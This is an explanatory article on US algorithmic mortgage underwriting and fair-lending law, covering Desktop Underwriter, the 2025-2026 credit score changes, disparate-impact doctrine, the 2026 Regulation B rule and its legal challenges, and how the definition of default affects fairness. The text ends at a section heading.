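# Algorithmic mortgage lending and fair-lending law: how credit models are built and where fairness work enters

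## How a mortgage application becomes a decision

Mortgage lenders in the United States use statistical models and written rules together to decide applications. The models estimate how likely a borrower is to stop paying. The rules set out which loans are acceptable, what they cost and when staff may make an exception. Two federal statutes forbid discrimination in these decisions. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers housing, including mortgages. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) covers all types of credit, and a federal rule, Regulation B, implements it.

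A protected characteristic is a trait, such as race or sex, that lenders may not legally base decisions on. Disparate treatment is treating an applicant differently because of one. Disparate impact is unjustified harm to a protected group from a practice that appears neutral, whether or not the harm was intended. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022) gives an old example of disparate treatment from testimony to Congress, in which witnesses described lenders that made single women bring a male co-signer. A minimum credit score that excludes more applicants of one race than of another is a typical target of a disparate-impact claim, though how far the law still covers such rules has been disputed since 2026.

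The company that takes the application controls only part of the decision. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, buy most conventional mortgages (those without government insurance) and package them into securities, as The Mortgage Reports explains. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), part of the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), insures lenders against losses on another large group of loans. A lender that wants to sell or insure a loan must meet the buyer's or insurer's rules.

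### From the form to the recommendation

A hypothetical applicant wants to borrow $320,000 to buy a $400,000 house. The application form has questions about income, savings, debts and the property. It also has questions about race, ethnicity and sex, which the lender must report to the government but must not use in its decision.

The lender then orders a credit report that merges the files of the three national credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. Each file comes with a credit score, a three-digit summary of how the person has handled past debts, and the lender usually uses the middle score. The formula belongs to a score vendor, either FICO or its newer competitor VantageScore, which the three bureaus jointly own.

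The debt-to-income ratio compares the borrower's monthly debt payments with monthly income. At 7.2% interest over 30 years, principal and interest on this loan come to about $2,170 a month, and taxes and insurance might bring the housing cost to $2,700. With a $500 car payment, the total is $3,200, or 40% of a monthly income of $8,000. The loan-to-value ratio compares the loan with the value of the property, which an appraiser usually estimates. If the estimate matches the $400,000 price, the ratio is 80%. A lower appraisal would raise the ratio even if nothing about the borrower changed.

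All this goes into an automated underwriting system, software that combines a risk model with eligibility rules and returns a recommendation. Fannie Mae's system is Desktop Underwriter (DU), and Freddie Mac has its own. Fannie Mae's *Risk Factors Evaluated by DU* (2025) lists the inputs to the risk assessment. From the credit report DU takes the credit history, delinquent accounts, installment accounts, the share of available revolving credit in use, public records, foreclosures, collections and inquiries. From the rest of the application it takes:

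- the borrower's equity, liquid reserves, debt-to-income ratio and housing expense ratio, and whether the income varies;
- the type of property and whether the borrower will live in it;
- the loan's purpose, term and repayment pattern.

DU estimates risk from the underlying credit report rather than from the purchased credit score. On a DU loan, the FICO or VantageScore therefore mainly affects the price and whether the borrower meets any minimum score the lender sets.

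DU returns a risk recommendation, an eligibility finding, and a list of steps that the lender must complete before closing. Fannie Mae's *DU Underwriting Findings Report* (2019) warns that the documents on that list may not be enough for every borrower. The favorable risk recommendation is "Approve", and the unfavorable one is "Refer with Caution", which means that the combined risks exceed what Fannie Mae will accept on a DU loan, according to its *Refer with Caution* (2015). If the data were accurate, the lender cannot sell the loan to Fannie Mae as a DU loan. "Refer with Caution" is not yet a denial, because the lender may still try an FHA loan or keep the mortgage on its own books.

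### What the lender's staff decide

An underwriter, the employee who approves or refuses the loan, takes over from the software. Fannie Mae makes the lender responsible for checking that the data were accurate, that the borrower can repay, that the property is adequate collateral and that the loan is eligible for delivery to Fannie Mae. The lender must also verify and document the borrower's assets, debts and the source and amount of income. This work takes a good deal of judgment. For example, the decision whether to count two years of irregular self-employment income in full can change the debt-to-income ratio more than any modeling choice.

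Staff have even more discretion when they underwrite manually. If errors in the credit report caused a "Refer with Caution", Fannie Mae expects the underwriter to have the credit bureau correct them and then resubmit the file. If there isn't enough time for that, or if extenuating circumstances caused the bad credit, the lender may underwrite the loan manually, provided the product allows it. Two applicants with the same error can therefore get different decisions because only one underwriter pursued the correction, and no test of the risk model would detect this.

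Lenders also add their own rules, called overlays, as do large companies that buy loans from smaller lenders. In *Announcement 2026-002 FHA Overlay Updates* (2026), Newrez lowered its minimum credit score for an FHA purchase program for disaster victims from 640 to 580, starting in January 2026, for loans with a favorable automated recommendation. Before then, an applicant with a score of 600 could have met FHA's requirements but still been turned down by any lender that depended on Newrez to buy the loan.

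*Wither AI* (Finkelstein, 2026) reported in June that even when lending is automated, laws and regulators still look for a human who is responsible for the loan, although the federal licensing statute for loan officers does not require AI loan officers to be licensed. The Mortgage Bankers Association, the lenders' trade body, recommended human oversight, testing and documentation in a white paper that month, according to *MBA white paper urges unified AI framework for mortgage lenders* (Wolak, 2026).

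### How the score rules changed in 2025 and 2026

For years DU refused any file with a representative score below 620. Fannie Mae replaced that floor with a minimum standard based on DU's own assessment of the credit report, for files created on or after November 16, 2025, according to its *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes* (2025). An applicant with a score of 612 now gets a full evaluation but may still fail it. Freddie Mac had already made a similar change, as National Mortgage Professional's *Fannie Mae Ending Its Hard 620 Score Cutoff* (2025) noted. Bill Pulte, head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates both companies, called the change a "small or nothing deal for underwriting", as quoted in Mortgage Professional's *Fannie Mae scraps minimum credit score for DU loans*.

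That is believable, since DU was already weighing the same credit histories. Manually underwritten loans still have minimum scores, and Pennymac's *Fannie Mae Minimum Credit Score Updates*, a notice to the lenders whose loans it buys, kept a 620 minimum for one refinancing program, RefiNow.

Until 2026 a lender selling to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac had to use Classic FICO, a group of older FICO formulas. The 2018 Credit Score Competition Act directs FHFA to set up a process for approving other scores. The first result came in April 2026, when FHFA and HUD announced that they would accept VantageScore 4.0 and FICO Score 10T (Orrick, *Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, and FHA announce new credit score models*, 2026). Both scores use trended data, which track a borrower's balances over time, and count rent payments where the bureaus have them (Baynes, *FHFA clears the decks for FICO 10T implementation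 and Classic FICO retirement*, 2026).

New credit scores have been approved and put into use on separate schedules. Fannie Mae's *VantageScore 4.0 Broad Lender Availability* (2026) opened that score to all approved lenders on September 9. Lenders can choose between it and Classic FICO, but they must obtain the chosen score from all three bureaus and use the same model for every borrower on a loan. Manually underwritten loans still require Classic FICO. FICO 10T cannot yet be used for loans to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac. FHFA's targets, all subject to change, are first deliveries in December 2027, a limited rollout in April 2028 and general use in September 2028, when Classic FICO retires. Liezel Once (2026) reported in *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T* that FHA will accept both new scores sooner, for cases opened from January 1, 2027.

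Lenders have taken up the option quickly. Fannie Mae counted a VantageScore on 37% of the conventional applications created in DU in September 2026, though lenders may not have used that score. The share is lower among finished loans. VantageScore's own figures put it at just over 20% of mortgages securitized in October, up from 5% in September (Rodriguez, 2026, *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market*).

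The two formulas can give the same person quite different scores. An executive at United Wholesale Mortgage, a large lender, described borrowers with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708. A loan originator whom Once also quotes expects the opposite for people with long credit files. These anecdotes don't establish which groups of borrowers gain on average, but they do show that a score depends on the vendor's formula as well as the borrower's conduct, and the lender now chooses the formula.

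The number of credit bureaus a lender must consult is still undecided. The Mortgage Bankers Association wants a single score to suffice for borrowers at 700 or above, while the bureaus' trade association defends the three-bureau report on safety grounds. According to *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore* (Bolivar, 2026), FHFA was still considering a two-bureau version in late October. FHA intends to keep the three-bureau report.

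### The price and the sale

The lender also has to price an approved loan. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac charge upfront fees, called loan-level price adjustments, on the loans they buy. They publish these fees in grids, and the main grid lists them by credit score and loan-to-value ratio. The lender usually passes the fee on to the borrower, at closing or through a higher interest rate, and adds its own margin. On the invented applicant's $320,000 loan, each percentage point of fee costs $3,200.

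Since October 1, 2026, the same grid has applied to both scores. Bolivar reported that lenders previously had to subtract 20 points from a VantageScore before looking up the fee. For the borrower with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708, the deduction would have left 688, still well above the FICO score. The full 708 now counts. Rocket Mortgage said that borrowers who saved money with the new score saved an average of $1,600 at closing, a figure that excludes those who saved nothing. The lender decides which score to use, and some lenders order both, so a borrower's fee can depend on whether the lender compares them.

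The lender closes the loan, delivers it with a record of the score model it used, and uses the proceeds to make new loans. A lender that keeps its mortgages has far more freedom. Subject to banking and fair-lending law, it can set its own standards and prices and build its own underwriting model, which statistically estimates how likely an applicant is to default.

### Risk estimate, cut-off and price

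People in lending, and their critics, use "the model" for three things. The risk estimate is the applicant's predicted chance of default, such as 5%. The cut-off is the estimated risk above which the lender refuses an application. The price is what an approved borrower pays. Statistics can show whether a risk estimate is accurate, but not how much risk a lender should accept or how much its prices should rise with risk.

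The recent changes affected different parts of this process. When Fannie Mae dropped the 620 floor, it replaced one cut-off with another but did not change how DU assesses risk. The single grid changed only the price. A borrower with a VantageScore of 708 was no safer on October 1 than on September 30. Accepting VantageScore did change a risk measure, the one used in the price grid and in lenders' own minimums. A complaint that "the algorithm" is unfair to some group could concern any of these parts, and fixing one may not change the others.

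### What the public records contain

Outsiders who want to check these decisions rely mostly on HMDA data, the loan-level records that lenders must report under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975. Congress passed the act in response to redlining, the practice of refusing to lend in neighborhoods where people of color lived. Regulation B generally forbids creditors to ask applicants about race or sex, as Kumar and colleagues explain. HMDA is the main exception, and it is why mortgage lenders ask. This makes discrimination much easier to study in mortgage lending than in credit cards or car loans, where researchers often have to guess race from surnames and addresses.

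HMDA records cover refusals as well as loans, and include income, loan amount, property value and the debt-to-income and loan-to-value ratios, some of them rounded or grouped. The public version omits the credit score and the automated system's recommendation, although most lenders report both to regulators. Two applicants with incomes of $96,000 and identical ratios look alike in the public file even if one has a credit score of 780 and the other 600. Neither the public file nor the regulators' version includes cash reserves or the detail of the credit report. Both also omit what happened after closing, so HMDA data cannot show whether a lender's risk estimates were right. The data also leave out people whom a lender discouraged before they applied. Kumar and colleagues conclude that HMDA data alone can neither prove nor disprove discrimination, and that studies using them are usually contentious.

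### A lender with two groups of applicants

A simple hypothetical lender helps keep the parts of the decision separate. It receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, A and B. Every applicant falls into one of two bands, with a default risk of 2% or 20%, and the lender approves only the 2% band.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| At 2% default risk | 800 | 500 |
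| At 20% default risk | 200 | 500 |
| Approved | 800 | 500 |
| Refused | 200 | 500 |

The risk estimates are correct by assumption, so about 20 of every 100 people in the 20% band would default, in either group. The lender never looks at group membership, and everyone it approves pays the same rate. Any cut-off between 2% and 20% would produce the same approvals. A cut-off above 20% would approve everybody, and the lender would have to cover the extra losses from its profits or higher prices.

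The example leaves open why B has more people in the riskier band. Lower incomes, past discrimination or thinner savings could all produce these numbers, and the lender's arithmetic would be the same in each case. Unlike the lender in the example, real lenders don't know the risks and have to estimate them from the records of earlier borrowers, most of whom a lender had already chosen to approve.

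## What fair-lending law requires of a lender

The hypothetical lender approves 80% of group A and 50% of group B without looking at group membership. Whether it has broken the law depends on the statute, on what a plaintiff can prove about the cut-off and, since July 2026, on whether a court accepts the federal government's new reading of ECOA.

### Whom the two statutes protect

ECOA forbids creditors to discriminate against an applicant in any aspect of a credit transaction. The 1974 act covered only sex and marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, color, religion, national origin and age, as well as income from public assistance and the good-faith use of rights under federal consumer credit law. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over Regulation B from the Federal Reserve Board in 2011.

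The Fair Housing Act covers race, color, religion, sex, national origin, disability and familial status, which mostly means having children at home. Its lending section applies to loans to buy, improve or maintain a home and to loans secured by one, including second mortgages and home equity lines, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a National Consumer Law Center guide for consumer attorneys. Most mortgage applicants can therefore use both statutes, but their lists of protected characteristics differ. An applicant refused a loan for being 70 would need ECOA, while one refused for using a wheelchair would need the Fair Housing Act.

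Regulation B allows a lender to use age as a predictor in a statistically sound scoring system, as long as the system doesn't count an elderly applicant's age against them. The system may not use any other protected characteristic as a variable.

### How plaintiffs prove disparate treatment

Plaintiffs can prove disparate treatment without showing that anyone was hostile. Some have direct evidence, such as a loan officer's remark or a written rule like the old demand for a male co-signer. Others compare the files of applicants with similar incomes, debts and credit histories to show that the lender treated them differently. For example, an underwriter might have had credit-report errors corrected for white applicants but not for Black ones, even if the same software assessed every file. The lender gives its reason for the difference, and the plaintiffs try to show that the reason is a pretext.

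A model that omits protected characteristics and applies one formula to every applicant rarely leads to a disparate-treatment claim. The official commentary in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) says this about credit scoring in general, and adds that disparate treatment could still occur when staff combine a score with their own discretion.

Proxies, variables that carry information about a protected characteristic, are an exception. A lender that used ZIP codes to keep out Black applicants would be liable for disparate treatment, even though a ZIP code is neutral on its face. The plaintiff would have to prove that purpose, which is hard when a person wrote the rule and harder when a developer lets an algorithm choose among hundreds of variables and has no particular intention about any of them. Much of the argument about disparate impact in automated lending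 comes from this difficulty.

### The three steps of a disparate-impact claim

Disparate impact began in employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school diploma and passing test scores for certain jobs. The requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and the company had not shown that the requirements were related to job performance. The Federal Reserve Board extended the idea to credit in 1977, when it added what it called the "effects test" to Regulation B. HUD wrote its own version for housing in 2013. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026) summarizes HUD's rule as defining a discriminatory effect, describing when a lender may justify a practice that has one, and allocating the burdens of proof.

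The plaintiff first identifies a specific practice and proves that it causes a disparity. In the example, the practice is the cut-off and the disparity is the 30-percentage-point gap between the groups' approval rates. How large a gap has to be is a separate statistical and legal question.

If the plaintiff succeeds, HUD's rule requires the lender to prove that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest. Avoiding losses is an obvious candidate. The hypothetical lender could show that people in the refused band default ten times as often as those in the approved band, and many lenders could produce similar evidence for their own models. A lender whose cut-off was unrelated to repayment would lose at this point.

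A plaintiff can still win against a justified practice by proving that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same interest. Suppose the lender could buy rent-payment records, and the records showed that 200 of the 500 refused applicants in group B, and 50 of the 200 in group A, had a default risk of 2%. The remaining refused applicants would then have an average risk of about 32% in group B and 26% in group A, above the band's average of 20%. Approving the reliable renters would raise approvals to 850 in group A and 700 in group B. The gap would fall from 30 points to 15, and the default rate among approved borrowers would stay at 2%. If the records were cheap, the lender would have trouble defending its old model.

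In practice, less disparate alternatives are usually more expensive or less accurate, and the two federal rules differed on how much of either a lender had to accept. The old commentary to Regulation B, which NCLC reproduces, allowed a practice that met a legitimate business need unless the lender could reasonably meet that need "as well" by less disparate means. HUD's rule doesn't include the words "as well". A model that is slightly less accurate but much less disparate would probably not qualify as an alternative under the Regulation B commentary, but it might under HUD's rule.

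### The limits set in 2015

In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court confirmed by five votes to four that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. The Inclusive Communities Project, a Dallas nonprofit that helps low-income families find housing, had sued the Texas agency that distributes tax credits for low-income housing. It alleged that the agency granted too many credits in mostly Black inner-city areas and too few in mostly white suburbs. The Court also set limits on disparate-impact claims that matter a great deal to lenders.

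Besides showing a statistical disparity, the plaintiff must identify a policy of the defendant and show that it caused the disparity, a requirement the Court called "robust causality". Comparing a lender's denial rates by race in HMDA data therefore doesn't complete even the first step of a claim. The plaintiff has to name the minimum score, overlay, variable or cut-off that produced the difference. The Court left open whether an entire underwriting model with hundreds of inputs can count as one policy.

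The Court also said that the case against the Texas agency should fail if federal law left the agency little discretion. A lender that simply follows Desktop Underwriter could try a similar argument about Fannie Mae's standards, but those are a buyer's terms, and no law requires the lender to sell to Fannie Mae. The argument would not help the lender defend its own overlays.

The Court also said that businesses must have room to explain the valid interests behind their policies, and that the act reaches only "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers". It warned that liability based on statistics alone could lead defendants to adopt numerical quotas, which would raise serious constitutional questions. It told lower courts to focus on removing the offending practice by race-neutral means, but it accepted that people may be aware of race when they try to solve such problems. Both sides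 of the current dispute quote this opinion.

### Executive Order 14281 and the new Regulation B

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy". It sets a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and directs agencies to review the rules that impose it. According to the order, this liability creates a nearly insurmountable presumption of discrimination wherever outcomes differ. That is questionable as a description of the test courts apply under the Fair Housing Act, because *Inclusive Communities* requires proof of causation and lets the defendant justify the challenged policy.

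An executive order can change agencies' rules and enforcement, but it cannot repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court. In September 2025, HUD issued a memorandum prioritizing claims of intentional discrimination, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. In December, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its regulation on federally funded programs.

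The CFPB went further by amending Regulation B. It proposed the changes in November 2025, received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the proposal unchanged on April 22, 2026. The rule, which took effect on July 21, replaced a sentence stating that Congress had intended an effects test with one stating the opposite: "The Act does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". New commentary permits criteria that are neutral on their face, except proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected characteristic.

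Because the new commentary includes the word "advantaging," a lender that chose a neutral variable to raise approvals for one racial group might also face a disparate-treatment claim. This affects lenders that look for less discriminatory models, and whether they may use protected data in training.

The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying. The old version covered "acts or practices" that might put off a reasonable person, which NCLC read to include where a lender put its branches and whom it hired to take applications. The new version covers only words and images, and only if the lender knows or should know that they would make a reasonable person expect worse treatment because of a protected characteristic. Encouraging one group to apply no longer counts as discouraging another. NCLC expects these changes to increase digital redlining, in which lenders show their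 best products online to selected audiences, but the rule has not been in force long enough to test this prediction. The Fair Housing Act still applies to redlining in mortgage lending.

### The argument over "on the basis of"

ECOA makes it unlawful to discriminate against an applicant "on the basis of" race, sex and the other listed traits. The CFPB reads this phrase as referring to a lender's reasons, not the results of its policies. It relies on the Supreme Court's method in *Inclusive Communities*, which looks for statutory language about the consequences of actions. The Fair Housing Act's section on sales and rentals makes it unlawful to refuse to sell or rent a home, or to "otherwise make unavailable" a home, because of race. The job-discrimination laws similarly refer to actions that "otherwise adversely affect" an employee, but ECOA contains neither phrase.

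Critics start from the same phrase, "on the basis of". NCLC points out that the Supreme Court used it in *Griggs*, and that Congress amended ECOA five years later with *Griggs* in mind. Other commenters noticed that ECOA switches to "because" for public-assistance income and for the exercise of consumer rights, which might mean that "on the basis of" is broader. The CFPB attributes the switch to grammar, since "on the basis of" would read awkwardly in those clauses. It also observes that the statute in *Griggs* used "because of", so the choice between the two phrases is weak evidence either way. This seems right, but it also weakens any argument that "on the basis of" clearly requires intent.

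The Fair Housing Act's separate section on real-estate lending is a harder comparison for the CFPB. It forbids businesses to "discriminate against any person" in a loan because of race or another listed trait. The section closely resembles ECOA and has no phrase like "otherwise make unavailable," but the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it allows disparate-impact claims.

The CFPB replies that the Court gave little explanation and relied on clues that ECOA lacks. One is an exemption that lets appraisers consider factors other than race, religion and other protected characteristics. Appraisers would not need this exemption if the section banned only intentional discrimination, so it suggests that using neutral factors could otherwise be unlawful. ECOA's exemptions instead let lenders ask about or consider protected characteristics in certain situations, which would otherwise be disparate treatment.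 The reply is serious, but a court that accepted it would have to find that two similarly worded bans on lending discrimination, passed within a few years of each other, have different scopes.

ECOA's history supports the critics. A Senate report on the 1976 amendments described courts and agencies as "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices" and cited *Griggs* as a guide. In 1994 the Justice Department, HUD and the banking regulators jointly accepted disparate-impact claims under ECOA. Commenters told the CFPB that in 1995 and 1997 Congress had rejected bills that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination. The CFPB answers that committee reports are not law and that inaction by a later Congress proves little. Supporters of the rule added that the reports came two years after Congress wrote the original ban.

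Another textual dispute concerns ECOA's punitive damages provision, which requires courts to consider the extent to which a violation was intentional. Critics conclude that a violation can therefore be unintentional. The CFPB thinks the phrase may simply distinguish degrees of intent, such as purposeful and reckless conduct.

The appeals courts haven't settled whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. By the CFPB's count, two have found that it does, in short discussions that did not analyze the text, and the Supreme Court later vacated one of those decisions on other grounds. Two more assumed that it does without deciding the question. One of these, the D.C. Circuit, noted that ECOA lacks effects-based language. That court would hear an appeal in the first suit against the new rule.

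The CFPB also has policy reasons. It fears that disparate-impact liability leads lenders to consider protected characteristics when they design policies, deters them from trying new policies, and burdens developers of AI models that could expand access to credit. Opponents answered that the proposal gave no examples of lenders doing this. They consider the effects test most useful for automated models, where intent is hardest to prove. The CFPB responds mainly that the statute's scope was for Congress to decide.

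Courts do not have to defer to the CFPB's new interpretation of ECOA, because the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) that judges must find the best meaning of a statute for themselves. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's advisory *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* calls it unclear whether courts will agree with the interpretation. Borrowers can still file disparate-impact claims under ECOA and ask a judge to reject the CFPB's reading. But ECOA protects creditors that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down.

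### Special purpose credit programs

ECOA has long allowed some deliberate preferences. A special purpose credit program offers credit to a class of people with particular needs, and the lender may turn away applicants outside the class. The statute allows programs authorized by government, those run by nonprofits, and those run by for-profit companies that meet the CFPB's standards. A bank could, for example, offer down-payment help to Black first-time buyers if it had a written plan and evidence that those buyers would probably be refused credit or get worse terms under its usual standards.

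The 2026 rule changes the standards only for for-profit companies. These companies may no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies. They may still use other protected characteristics, such as age, but must show that, without the program, the characteristic would have kept each borrower from getting the credit. A program no longer qualifies if it offers better terms to people who could have borrowed anyway. The written plan must also explain why a program that doesn't use protected characteristics could not meet the same need.

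NCLC considers these conditions so burdensome that for-profit programs will practically disappear. The rule itself requires that outcome for programs based on race or sex. For other programs, it is a plausible forecast, since lenders seldom have evidence that a particular person would have been denied a loan because of age or marital status. PYMNTS's *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers* (2026) reported that in June the CFPB withdrew its earlier guidance on these programs.

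The Fair Housing Act has no exemption for special purpose credit programs like the one in ECOA, so mortgage lenders can face legal challenges even where ECOA protects them. HUD has been investigating Wells Fargo over programs meant to expand homeownership among households of color. On November 18, 2026, a group of states wrote to the bank to oppose the investigation, according to *Attorney General Bonta Supports Fair Lending Programs and Practices* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). Federal officials tell a bank in this position that its program may be illegal discrimination, while state officials tell it that the program is lawful and valuable.

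### The suits against the rule

Four organizations filed the first suit on May 27, 2026, in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. Two are advocacy groups, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy. The other two, the consulting firm BLDS and the software company SolasAI, help lenders test for discrimination. Both companies expect less demand for their services under the new rule, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*. Their commercial interest may help the plaintiffs show the concrete injury that a federal court requires, and it doesn't weaken the legal argument.

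WBK, a law firm that follows mortgage regulation, lists the grounds of the complaint. The plaintiffs argue that:

- the rule contradicts the text and purpose of ECOA, and the CFPB had no power to create safe harbors for certain statements;
- the CFPB reversed its position without adequate reasons, evidence or analysis of costs and benefits;
- the CFPB skipped required steps for small businesses, allowed too little time for comments and failed to answer important ones;
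- the acting director who issued the rule did not hold the office lawfully.

Most of these grounds would let a judge strike down the rule without deciding whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. The old Regulation B would then return. A judge could also strike down only part of the rule, because the CFPB wrote it so that its parts could survive separately.

The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule took effect on schedule. Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, reports that Judge Beryl Howell set a timetable for written arguments that runs until January 12, 2027. The blog expects the losing side to appeal and the case to eventually reach the Supreme Court, and says the conservative majority there may well agree with the CFPB.

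The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed a second suit on October 29, in the federal district court in Massachusetts. They challenge the same three changes, according to Rouzer's (2026) announcement for the National Consumer Law Center, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. The center and the Legal Defense Fund represent the plaintiffs. Neither court has decided whether the rule is valid. The cases are in different appeals circuits, so they could produce conflicting rulings.

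### HUD's proposal to drop its own rule

HUD issued its disparate-impact rule in 2013 and rewrote it in 2020. The 2020 version was intended to reflect *Inclusive Communities*, but a Massachusetts court blocked it before it took effect, and HUD restored the 2013 test in 2023. On January 14, 2026, HUD published a proposal to delete the test and leave the matter to the courts (HUD, 2026). HUD cites Executive Order 14281, a wish to remove unnecessary regulation, and *Loper Bright*, under which judges no longer owe deference to HUD's interpretation. It also argues that the rule no longer reflects current case law.

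HUD had not finalized this proposal by mid-2026. Lehman's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* (2026), written in late April, discusses what would happen if HUD finalized it, and NCLC still called it a proposal at least a month later. The 2013 test remains in the regulations until a final rule removes it.

A final HUD rule would matter less than the change to Regulation B. The CFPB asserts that ECOA does not allow disparate-impact claims. HUD makes no such assertion about the Fair Housing Act, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor noted, and could hardly do so after the Supreme Court's 2015 decision. Plaintiffs would still sue under the statute, and courts would apply their own precedents. But the rule would remove the single written test that sets out who must prove what, so lenders that operate in several circuits could then face different burdens of proof.

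HUD's choice of cases has a more immediate effect on borrowers. Those with strong disparate-impact complaints can no longer count on HUD to pursue them, and few can afford the statistical work themselves.

### State law and the objection to race-conscious choices

State laws against credit discrimination apply even if the federal rules change. Every state except Mississippi has such a law, though not all cover disparate impact. NCLC counts California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws. New York's financial regulator reminded lenders in a letter that decisions with a disparate impact may violate state law. Maryland added protections against discriminatory effects to its fair-housing statute in May 2026.

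New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights adopted a disparate-impact rule in December 2025 under the state's Law Against Discrimination, which covers lending as well as housing and employment. The rule sets out the familiar test of disparity, justification and less discriminatory alternative. A lender that takes applications in New Jersey therefore has to consider effects that the CFPB no longer recognizes as a violation of ECOA. State rules like this one may also be challenged, because Executive Order 14281 directs the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides them.

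The Mortgage Bankers Association argues that New Jersey's rule forces lenders to make race-conscious choices. To look for a less discriminatory alternative, a lender has to compare outcomes by race. If the lender then adopts the model with the smaller gap, it has chosen that model partly because of its racial effects. The CFPB makes the same argument about ECOA and quotes Justice Antonin Scalia's complaint that such laws "place a racial thumb on the scales". If the argument is correct, a lender could face a disparate-impact claim for keeping its model and a disparate-treatment claim for changing it.

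There are good answers to part of this. As opponents of the CFPB's rule pointed out, approving one borrower doesn't usually take a loan away from another, whereas universities and employers have limited places. A lender that replaces an inaccurate variable with a better one also still applies the same formula to every applicant. In the example with rent records, some members of both groups gain and nobody loses an approval.

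The objection is stronger when the alternative model is no more accurate than the original, or when it refuses some people the original would have approved. The lender then has no reason for the change apart from the disparity. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court permitted awareness of race and warned against quotas, but did not address where a choice between two underwriting models falls. Lenders that want to be safe however courts rule would look first for alternatives they could defend on business grounds alone.

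### Which claims remain open

The table shows the position for mortgage lending in December 2026.

| Claim | Who can bring it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment under ECOA or the Fair Housing Act | Borrowers and federal agencies | Open, including for proxies that a lender chose on purpose |
| Disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act | Borrowers, and fair-housing groups that can show injury | Open under the 2015 decision, with or without HUD's rule |
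| The same claim, brought by the government | HUD and the Justice Department | Legally possible but against current federal policy |
| Disparate impact under ECOA | Borrowers | Open only if a court rejects the CFPB's reading |
| The same claim, brought by the CFPB | CFPB | Closed while the 2026 rule stands |
| Discouragement under ECOA | Mainly federal agencies | Narrower since July 2026 |
| Disparate impact under state law | State officials and, in many states, borrowers | Open where state law provides for it |

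The European Union regulates credit-scoring systems more directly. Its AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Developers must manage risks, examine their data for bias, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible, and lenders must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. These duties apply before anyone complains, whereas an American disparate-impact claim begins when someone finds a disparity. The act does not give rejected borrowers a disparate-impact claim, so they have to rely on separate European and national equality laws. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for credit scoring.

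## Choosing what to predict and which data to use

Before fitting a model, a lender that builds its own underwriting model has to decide which event to predict, which past loans to train on, and which facts about each applicant to include. A better algorithm usually can't fix a bad decision, and each decision can create an unintended gap between groups.

### What counts as default

"Default" can mean anything from one late payment to a foreclosure. Credit scores usually predict whether a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind on a debt within 24 months. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) used the same definition to study US mortgage applicants. A milder definition, such as a single missed card payment, would have included more of the people who later defaulted on a mortgage, but also many who never did.

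The choice of what to predict matters for fairness when some borrowers have less steady incomes than others. Suppose that 4 of every 100 borrowers lose their homes, whether they are salaried or self-employed, and that another 6 of every 100 salaried borrowers and 12 of every 100 self-employed ones miss a payment and then catch up. A model that predicts any late payment would put the risk at 10% for salaried borrowers and 16% for the self-employed, while a model that predicts foreclosure would put it at 4% for both. Both models would be accurate, and it is a business decision whether late payments that borrowers make up are worth avoiding. Research that Blattner and Nelson cite finds that minority and low-income workers' earnings are more exposed to recessions, so a similar gap could open between racial groups.

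A strict definition of default, such as foreclosure, gives the lender fewer examples and a longer wait for them, because foreclosures are rare and slow. Any fixed window leaves out loans too new to have completed it, and a 24-month window ignores the last 28 years of a 30-year mortgage. The lender must also decide whether to count forbearance, an agreement to pause payments, as default. Blattner and Nelson cite evidence that forbearance is more common among low-income borrowers and in areas with more minority residents, so either choice will affect some groups more than others.

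The dates of the sample also affect what a lender can learn from it. In *Algorithmic Fairness in Mortgage Lending*, Lee and Floridi (2020) chose applications from 2011 because house prices then rose, so any default was more likely to reflect the borrower than the economy. A lender that did the same could compare borrowers with less distortion from the economy, but would not learn which of them would keep up their payments in a downturn.

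### Models that predict approval

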